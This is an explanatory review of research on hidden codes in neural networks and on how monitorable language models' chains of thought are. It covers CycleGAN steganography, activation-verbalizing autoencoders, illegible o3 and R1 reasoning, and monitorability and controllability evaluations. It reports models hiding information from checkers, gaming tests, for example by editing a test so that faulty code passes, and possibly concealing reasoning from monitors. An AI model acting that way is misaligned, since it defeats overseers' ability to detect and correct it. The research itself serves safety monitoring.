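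An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a network produce an output the attacker chose. Chu and colleagues made adversarial examples for $G$ by adjusting a map's pixels until $G$ produced a particular aerial photograph. This worked from almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. $G$ could therefore produce a photograph of one place from what looked like a map of another.

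The cycle-consistency loss trains $F$ to find a map that makes $G$ produce a particular photograph, much as the attacker does. Because $G$ was trained alongside $F$, the change needed to make it produce a chosen photograph shrank as training continued. Chu and colleagues warn that any loss that passes one network's output through another may encourage this.

A person checking these maps would have seen plausible streets and learned little about what $G$ was using. The discriminator kept the maps looking natural, but that doesn't show that $G$ relies on their visible content. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels so that $F$ could store the extra details openly, but they left this for future work.

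### Describing a model's activations in words

Researchers now use the same structure to study language models. At each token, a model computes activations, lists of thousands of numbers that hold its internal state and that people can't interpret directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at a very similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

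The second model is there because nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, so researchers can't simply mark a description right or wrong. They score the reconstruction instead. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}(m)$ the reconstruction from description $m$, and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(m)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

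A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7.

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the true activations from these descriptions. The reconstruction score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true.

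A warm start and a KL penalty help keep the explanations readable. Before the reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the pair explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60 and 80 percent. The KL penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from its starting point.

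In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even while the reconstruction improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits the warm start with preventing descriptions that only the reconstructor can use, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code. They haven't seen this happen, though they found that the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

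### Tests for a hidden code

If the reconstructor relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, rewording the description should damage the reconstruction, much as saving the map as a JPEG did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and these drops did not grow over training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the score substantially, but these changes also removed information.

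Denamganaï used 60 conversations to measure how rewording affects a publicly released pair of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 0 means no damage, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction moved as far as it would with a description of a different conversation.

| Change to the description | Median damage |
|---|---|
| Another model rewords it and keeps its meaning | 0.021 |
| Same words in shuffled order | 0.152 |

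The reconstruction identified the right activation among 40 in 91.7 percent of cases, both before and after the rewording. Denamganaï takes the larger effect of shuffling as a sign that the pair's private convention lies mostly in word order. But shuffling also destroys ordinary English meaning, so the result is weak evidence of a private code. About 5 percent of the rewordings caused damage above 0.25, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

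Denamganaï also replaced the reconstructor with one from a different model's pair and tested how well it could use the descriptions to pick out a true account of a conversation. For Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor did as well as the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B's, the original partner had a 12-point advantage, which suggests that the pair shared some private convention, but the advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. Earlier work by Audrey Anurin, which Denamganaï summarises, found that another model's reconstructor could still use the descriptions, but lost roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

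Editing a description gives more direct evidence that its words matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts.

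This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and again adding the difference to the activation, made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit did not introduce the word "odd", so the reconstructor must have used some of the sentence's meaning.

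These tests don't show that the reconstructor uses most of what a description says, because rewording a passage it ignores doesn't worsen the reconstruction either. According to Denamganaï, when Hiskias Dingeto reversed the main claims in Qwen's descriptions one at a time, only about 2 percent of the reversals noticeably worsened the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto concludes that models can pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist or by using private codes. An auditor therefore needs to change the meaning as well as the wording, and check that changing the meaning worsens the reconstruction more.

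### Why text hid less than the maps did

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. Raising or lowering each by one level would be invisible and could store about 24 kilobytes. The descriptions are under 500 tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens they could carry at most about one kilobyte, and only if any token could follow any other. Readable English leaves much less room, mostly in choices such as which synonym to use.

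The networks also had different starting points. CycleGAN's two networks began with no convention linking fine texture to roofs or trees, so they could develop their own. The verbalizer and reconstructor began as language models that could already use English, and the warm start trained them to use it for this task. The KL penalty then helped keep the text fluent, as the language-model score did in the translation game.

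How the producer learns probably matters too. In an image network, training can calculate how each pixel should change to reduce the error, which makes it easy to build a precise code out of tiny adjustments. The verbalizer gets only a score for each complete description, so it must find useful wording by trial and error. Neither study separated the effects of these differences. The garbled runs without a warm start show that text can also carry a code no person can read, so using words does not by itself keep the message readable.

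### Fluent descriptions that are mostly false

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

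Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much reconstruction depends on the explanations being true. They trained one pair of networks for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another after asking Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. A stronger Claude model then judged how many of the resulting claims were plausible, meaning true of the text Qwen had read.

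| Measure | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

In the first pair, plausibility fell by almost two-thirds as reconstruction improved. The second pair almost caught up in reconstruction, though nearly everything it wrote was still false.

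Part of the explanation is that the reconstruction depends mostly on the last of a typical description's three paragraphs, which quotes or describes the final token. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. Even the false summaries usually quoted the final token correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained a pair on last paragraphs alone, it still explained 67 percent of the variance. The false statements may also have helped, since the reconstructor could learn which kinds of falsehood tend to go with which kinds of text.

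The training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner had every summary end with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because it took up part of a 150-token limit without providing any information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the activation can remain, because it still helps the reconstructor.

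Their pairs used a small, older model. The Opus 4.6 pair explained 61 percent of the variance, less than their pairs did, yet they cite plausibility rates for it of 64 percent for claims about themes and 24 percent for claims about details. A higher reconstruction score therefore doesn't indicate more truthful descriptions.

In Denamganaï's main experiment, a judge model had to pick a true account of a conversation from a list that also contained up to eight versions with one or two altered facts. Qwen's descriptions closed 12 percent of the gap between the judge's score with an unrelated description and a perfect score, and Gemma's closed 26 percent. Giving the judge the conversation itself closed almost all of it. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, Qwen's descriptions closed 73 percent of the gap. They conveyed what a conversation was about, but few of the facts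 that distinguished a true account from a similar false one.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* instead trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers and no reconstructor. The model therefore has no second network with which to develop a private code, but it can still invent details. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that the answers were often vague, and confidently wrong when the model was pressed for specifics. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation.

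Even unreliable descriptions can give investigators useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples that paired translated English questions with answers in the original language. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that auditors commonly use these tools before a model's release. In their tests, Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

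Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that information that helped more with reconstruction replaced information useful to an auditor. Repeating the original text word for word, for example, would also satisfy the training objective.

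To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded claims that a judge model could confirm and penalized those it could refute. This made the descriptions vague and hedged when applied throughout training, but substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other measures, when applied only for 50 steps at the end. The judge could check only claims about the text the model had read, so this reward does not directly test claims about what the model intends.

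## Reasoning text rewarded only for the final answer

A model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought and to read it. Reinforcement learning therefore changes both at once, as it did in the translation game, where two models trained together came to use "punk" for "child". The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right.

### Why the reward leaves the wording free

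DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a common way to train such a model. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

As in other policy-gradient training, this one number pushes the probability of every token in the response up or down.

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose also that eight responses, two correct and six wrong, switch into Chinese halfway through. If all responses are equally long, training neither encourages nor discourages the switch, because two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58. If three of the eight are correct instead, their advantages sum to 2.3, and training reinforces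 the switch. A habit unrelated to correctness is therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged on average, but it can spread by chance, and the reward does nothing to reverse this.

Two other forces favour ordinary language. The first is pretraining, which teaches the model to read and write human text. *Shape of Thought*, a study of training data for reasoning, suggests that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Human-written solutions became better training material after a language model paraphrased them, which moved them closer to the trained model's usual output. Just after pretraining, the text most familiar to a model is mostly human text, but this force could weaken as training changes what the model usually writes.

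The second force is the difficulty of the problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens. If one step gives 47 and a later step needs that number, writing it down is a reliable way to pass it on, and the model can already read human notation. But neither force requires full sentences, a single language, or words that keep their dictionary meanings.

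### The mixed languages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented case of a large model trained this way. Its developers started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They rewarded only correct answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer.

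They included a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the model's change but did not require it to stay close to the original model.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. A person can easily follow this change of style, but other changes made the text harder to read. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the several languages in the pretraining data.

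For the released model, R1, the developers added two anchors. They first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected. During reinforcement learning, they then added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

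A chain of thought with 190 English words out of 200 earns 0.95, on top of the reward for the answer.

To measure the effect of this second reward, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with it kept a stable share of target-language words and scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. Keeping to one language therefore had little effect on scores, at least in a model about a hundredth of R1's size. The lower coding score might mean that mixing languages helped a little, or only that the second reward competed with the first.

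Like the fluency score in the translation game, the language reward checks form and not meaning.

### A disputed measurement of R1

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that R1 and several other models, including some from the Qwen family, often wrote reasoning that made no sense to a reader. Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, removing the multiple-choice options to make them harder, and collected three responses to each. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its reasoning was complete gibberish.

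R1's weights are public, and Jose had used a copy hosted by an outside company, Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different host, Novita, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| Measure | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
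| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On questions where Targon's copy had averaged 7 or higher, 78 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of Novita's. If the gibberish had been an efficient private code, Targon's copy should have done at least as well as Novita's. A faulty installation of the model at Targon explains both the gibberish and the extra errors.

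Jose accepted this criticism and wrote that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also acknowledged that the grader had given some high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble reproducing illegible text with open models and describes further limits of AI judges.

Jose still thinks other tests in the paper suggest that the models got some use from their illegible text. In one test, Jose drew 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found little overall link between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible responses did clearly better or clearly worse. Illegible text could also be more helpful than no text but less helpful than clear reasoning. The rerun did not test this, because it compared two complete sets of responses and did not cut off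 the reasoning where it became unreadable.

### Legibility measured by a weaker model's success

Researchers can assess the legibility of reasoning without relying on a judge's opinion by measuring whether another reader can use it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, longer and longer opening portions of each chain and asked them to finish the problem. Their main measure is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions. For example, a small model that was right 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time after each successive quarter would score 50.

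More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81 percent but ranked eleventh of 12 for helping the small models. The pattern has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and ranked first for helping the small models. R1 ranked third, which fits the rerun better than Jose's original scores.

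A model can score low because its reasoning skips steps that a small model needs, even if the wording is ordinary. This may be true of GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning is fairly short and has the least repetition of the 12 models. A chain of thought can also score well by giving the answer away early. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the portions before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that reward training made any model's reasoning less useful. It also leaves out the leading closed models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

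### "Disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage"

The strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3, a closed model from 2025. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to its raw chains of thought. Their 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, gives excerpts and word counts. Schoen described the findings further in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

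In one trace discussed there, o3 had to fill in a survey about its preferences. Its reasoning included "let's inspect vantage of conversation, myself as ChatGPT", and then used "illusions" several times without a clear meaning. o3 also often uses "disclaim", "overshadow", "marinade" and "watchers". Near the start of reinforcement learning, these words were about as rare as in 2017 web text, but their frequency then rose steeply.

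Commenters on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quote the highest figure from the 2025 study, in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. At that rate, a word that made up one in ten million words on the web would make up about one in 170. The odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests of deception, so o3 wasn't using them only when it had something to hide.

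Schoen informally estimates that the words make good sense about a third of the time. In those cases they are close to ordinary English, as when o3 writes about giving the "illusion" of passing a test. Schoen could not find a clear meaning the rest of the time. Schoen's team had hoped to compile a dictionary of the terms but found that their meanings changed with context.

The meanings of some words also shifted during training, which a word count would not show. According to a model that judged the usage, "watchers" at first tended to refer to something within the task, such as a program that checks the answer. Later it increasingly referred to someone outside the task who was assessing the model being trained.

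Later OpenAI models keep some of these habits. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions". Schoen says models from GPT-5 onwards also sometimes end a sentence with a blank in quotation marks where the last word should be. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, as quoted in the same discussion, 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. These foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, and they were more frequent in repetitive stretches. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 had none of the strange vocabulary, but two examples are too few to establish a trend.

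People disagree about how typical o3's reasoning is. One participant has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families and found nothing as strange, although some of these models are more capable than o3. Schoen replies that their developers may have trained the reasoning to look normal, as DeepSeek did with R1, and that outsiders usually can't check. Another participant suggests that OpenAI's later models inherited o3's style because OpenAI started their training on reasoning written by o3. Nobody has tested these explanations by training the same model with and without the suspected cause, apart from DeepSeek, which ran a small experiment on language mixing.

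### Shorthand, leftovers or a code

Odd reasoning text could be shorthand, an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea. It could be a habit that spread by chance and has no function. It could also be encoded reasoning, where the wording carries information that a human reader would not find. Or the words may not matter, but each extra token lets the model do more computation. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the text and lets the model continue.

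| Explanation | Reword it, keeping the apparent meaning and length | Delete it | Replace it with filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Little change | Worse answers | Worse answers |
| Leftover | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Code in the wording | Worse answers | Worse answers | Worse answers |
| Room to compute | Little change | Worse answers | Little change |

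Real results would be messier than these predictions, because an editor has to understand shorthand to reword it correctly, and any edit can disrupt a model by giving it unfamiliar input.

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, ran the rewording test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a form that avoids the second problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics from an early version of the model. Roger then trained one copy of the pretrained model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the model had stored information in, say, the choice between bullets and numbers, the paraphrases should have scrambled it, and the second copy should have learned to reason less well. The two copies were almost equally accurate on 1,500 test samples.

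The paraphrases might have left part of such a code intact, but Roger assumed that they destroyed at least a fifth of it. Multiplying the small gap between the copies by five gives an upper limit of about 7 percentage points for the contribution of hidden content. The whole chain of thought raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so most of its benefit had to come from something that survives paraphrasing. The calculation is rough, because accuracy may not fall in proportion to the share of the code that is lost.

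Roger also tested the explanation that reasoning text simply gives a model room to compute, by training a weaker model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, as did a model trained to answer without reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered here. Newer models may differ. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week student project, cites work from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which recent models did better at mathematics when the prompt contained uninformative extra tokens. The students found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved when the prompt repeated the question several times.

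Paraphrasing can't detect a code based on meaning, such as one in which mentioning a topic stands for something else. The chains of thought Roger studied also had generous length limits and covered only mathematics, where Claude may have had little reason to develop a code. The result is good evidence against hidden content in the wording of one early-2025 model's reasoning, which looked normal to begin with.

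Nobody has published a comparable test on o3's odd words. Schoen has not published results on what the words do inside the model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which outsiders could examine freely, doesn't use them. Some indirect evidence suggests the words are leftovers from training. Repeating "disclaim" or "illusions" many times is an inefficient way to convey anything, and one o3 trace included a remark about needing to get "marinade" out of its brain.

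Schoen says the worst repetition appeared after safety training, in which OpenAI trained o3 directly on examples of reasoning. The earlier capabilities training produced new terms and shifted meanings but few repetitive loops, so rewarding only the final answer can't fully explain o3's most notorious passages.

Penalising long reasoning can make a model abbreviate, but this common explanation for shorthand doesn't seem to fit o3. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B was trained to keep its reasoning short, it reduced people's names to single letters, which a reader could still decode from the question. By contrast, o3 often copied out whole questions word for word, which a model under strong pressure to save tokens would be unlikely to do.

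Schoen's guess combines two of the explanations: some words become frequent for no particular reason, then sometimes become useful to the model. Schoen compares the result to private notes on a phone and thinks it is much closer to noise than to an elaborate code. This fits the estimate that a third of the uses make sense, but a code could fit it too, because a reader who didn't know the code would understand only the uses that happened to match English. The rewording and deletion tests would settle much of the question, but they require access to o3.

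### Reasoning in rhymes, emojis and ciphers

A model that could readily reason in any notation could hide its reasoning without a long period of drift. Current evidence suggests that models find this hard. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to reason in ciphers, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that they also struggle to follow instructions about how to reason.

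The students asked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason only in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers, and removed any text that broke the rule. The models answered better under most of these restrictions than with no reasoning. The exception was reasoning only in numbers on a set of multi-step questions written in words, where the models often gave an intermediate number as the final answer.

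The students also used a filter that allowed only emojis in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning. The model still did better on school mathematics than it did with no reasoning. A few transcripts used the emojis sensibly, but the students found little sign that these transcripts led to more correct answers. They think the emojis mostly gave the model room to compute, while keeping to the restriction took capacity away from the problem. A monitor could infer almost nothing from such text about how the model reached its answer, even though the text contained no hidden message.

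These tests measure what models can do when asked, but training could build an ability that prompting doesn't reveal. In other experiments, models learned to conceal reasoning when training penalised particular content in it. The students tried to train an emoji code directly by rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers with a high share of emojis in the reasoning. They hoped it would represent five apples as five apple emojis, but it learned to repeat long strings of the emojis from the example in its prompt.

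## How much a monitor can still learn from frontier models' reasoning

Developers of AI agents often have a second language model, called a monitor, read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything that looks wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be harmful, such as cheating on a test, or harmless, such as having used a hint. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability more broadly as how well people can tell from any available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

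Legible reasoning can still be hard to monitor. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the test until the faulty program passes. If its reasoning discusses the bug in clear English but never mentions the test, a person can read every word and miss the cheating. Reasoning can be oddly worded and still reveal cheating. An invented line such as "disclaim overshadow, just hardcode expected value" is poor English, but it would prompt a monitor to check the code. OpenAI found most of the reasoning models it tested fairly monitorable. Its tests included o3, the model with the strangest published reasoning.

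The same model can be easy to monitor for one property and hard to monitor for another. OpenAI found very low monitorability on a task called Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since a more capable one may notice more in the same text. A fair comparison between two agents therefore has to use the same monitor and test for the same property.

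### Why researchers expected reasoning to be informative

The best-known case for reading models' reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. The paper gives two reasons why it should work. Models have to write down intermediate steps on hard tasks, and they tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to.

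The first reason gives stronger protection, because a model must leave some trace in the text of any plan too complicated to work out internally, whereas it could lose a habit of writing things down without losing any ability. Korbak and colleagues also recognised that monitoring misses some misbehaviour. They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could remove it, such as grading the reasoning itself during training or adopting designs that do more of the reasoning in internal states.

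Reasoning could become less informative in at least three ways. Words could change their meaning, as "punk" did in the translation game. The model could do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down. Or it could write with a reader in mind and leave out what a monitor is looking for. A dictionary of the model's private terms would help only with the first.

### Three kinds of test

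OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 tests across 24 task environments. In an intervention test, researchers change the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can find evidence of the change's influence in the reasoning. A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its scoring.

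The main score, g-mean², combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones has a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9, so it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags runs by tossing a coin averages 0.25.

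A monitor with a good score can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If only one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor in this example would raise about 125 false alarms for each case of cheating it caught. A developer would need a much lower false alarm rate or a second check that costs little to run.

Intervention tests need a correction, because an agent given a hint might have found the answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that makes this correction:

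$$\text{Score} = \min\left(\frac{P(Z=1 \mid X=1,\, Y=1)}{R_{\text{effect}}},\; 1\right)$$

Here $X=1$ means the hint was present, $Y=1$ that the agent succeeded, and $Z=1$ that the monitor attributed the result to the hint. $R_{\text{effect}}$ is the smallest share of successes that must be due to the hint. If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with a hint and 20 percent without one, at least 40 of every 60 successes depend on the hint, so $R_{\text{effect}}$ is two-thirds. A monitor that attributes half of the successful runs to the hint scores 0.5 divided by two-thirds, or 0.75. Unlike g-mean², this score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every result to the hint would get the maximum score.

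Random variation can also distort intervention tests. Researchers usually discard questions on which the hint made no difference, but with few samples per question, a useless hint will sometimes appear to help. The monitor's score then drops because it missed an influence that did not exist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to choose the questions using one batch of responses and calculate the score from a fresh batch. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data with code for a similar correction, so other developers can run the same tests. Beam's developers found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task.

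### Reasoning length, model size and reinforcement learning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied in 2025, a monitor did much better when it read an agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer. When the agent was o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more if it could read o4-mini's chain of thought.

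To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests one possible reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can happen internally.

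A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept higher computing costs or slightly lower capability, a sacrifice OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence for the size of this tax is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

Reinforcement learning had little overall effect on monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, although monitorability rose in the early steps. OpenAI had reason to expect monitorability to fall, because limits on length encourage a model to reason less and the text can also drift by chance, as in the earlier example of responses that switch into Chinese. Two runs can't show what would happen with much more training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which tracked g-mean² over the course of training, found that the gains depend on the training data, so a developer can't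 assume that reinforcement learning will make a model's reasoning more informative.

A monitor can also ask the agent follow-up questions. OpenAI tried questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the agent could still see its earlier reasoning. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The agent's reasoning about the follow-up question was more revealing than its reply.

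### Two abilities that could defeat a monitor

These tests work only if agents sometimes misbehave or follow a hint. Although harmless tasks can still show whether a model's reasoning reveals how it reached its answer, the tests produce fewer cases to detect as developers train models to behave better. Researchers therefore also track two abilities that could help a model avoid detection.

The first is a model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can do without written reasoning. Researchers measure this by giving it problems and requiring an immediate answer. If it can solve only easy ones this way, it probably can't carry out an elaborate plan without writing some of it down. The problems are usually mathematical, so they provide only indirect evidence about planning.

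The second is CoT controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to add something, write in a particular style or leave something out. A model that can't do this when asked would probably have difficulty wording its reasoning to hide something from a monitor.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models in March 2026 and found that they complied with such instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of attempts. The models usually understood the request, and they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its final outputs 61.9 percent of the time but its reasoning only 2.7 percent of the time.

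Larger models had more control over their reasoning. Control fell with harder problems, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. Models did slightly better when told that a monitor was reading, but scores stayed low even when they had an incentive to evade the monitor. The researchers concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to undermine monitoring for now. They did not know why control was so low, which makes it hard to predict how long that will last. OpenAI said it would track the measure in its models from GPT-5.4 onwards.

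Neither ability measures monitorability directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' controllability with their results on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests. The relationship varied with both the instruction and the test. A model may be good at writing in a required style, for instance, without being good at hiding why it chose an answer.

### What makes the two abilities grow

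OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how each stage of development affects models' ability to do without written reasoning and their ability to control it. It found that models do better without written reasoning when their base model, the model produced by pretraining, has lower perplexity. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

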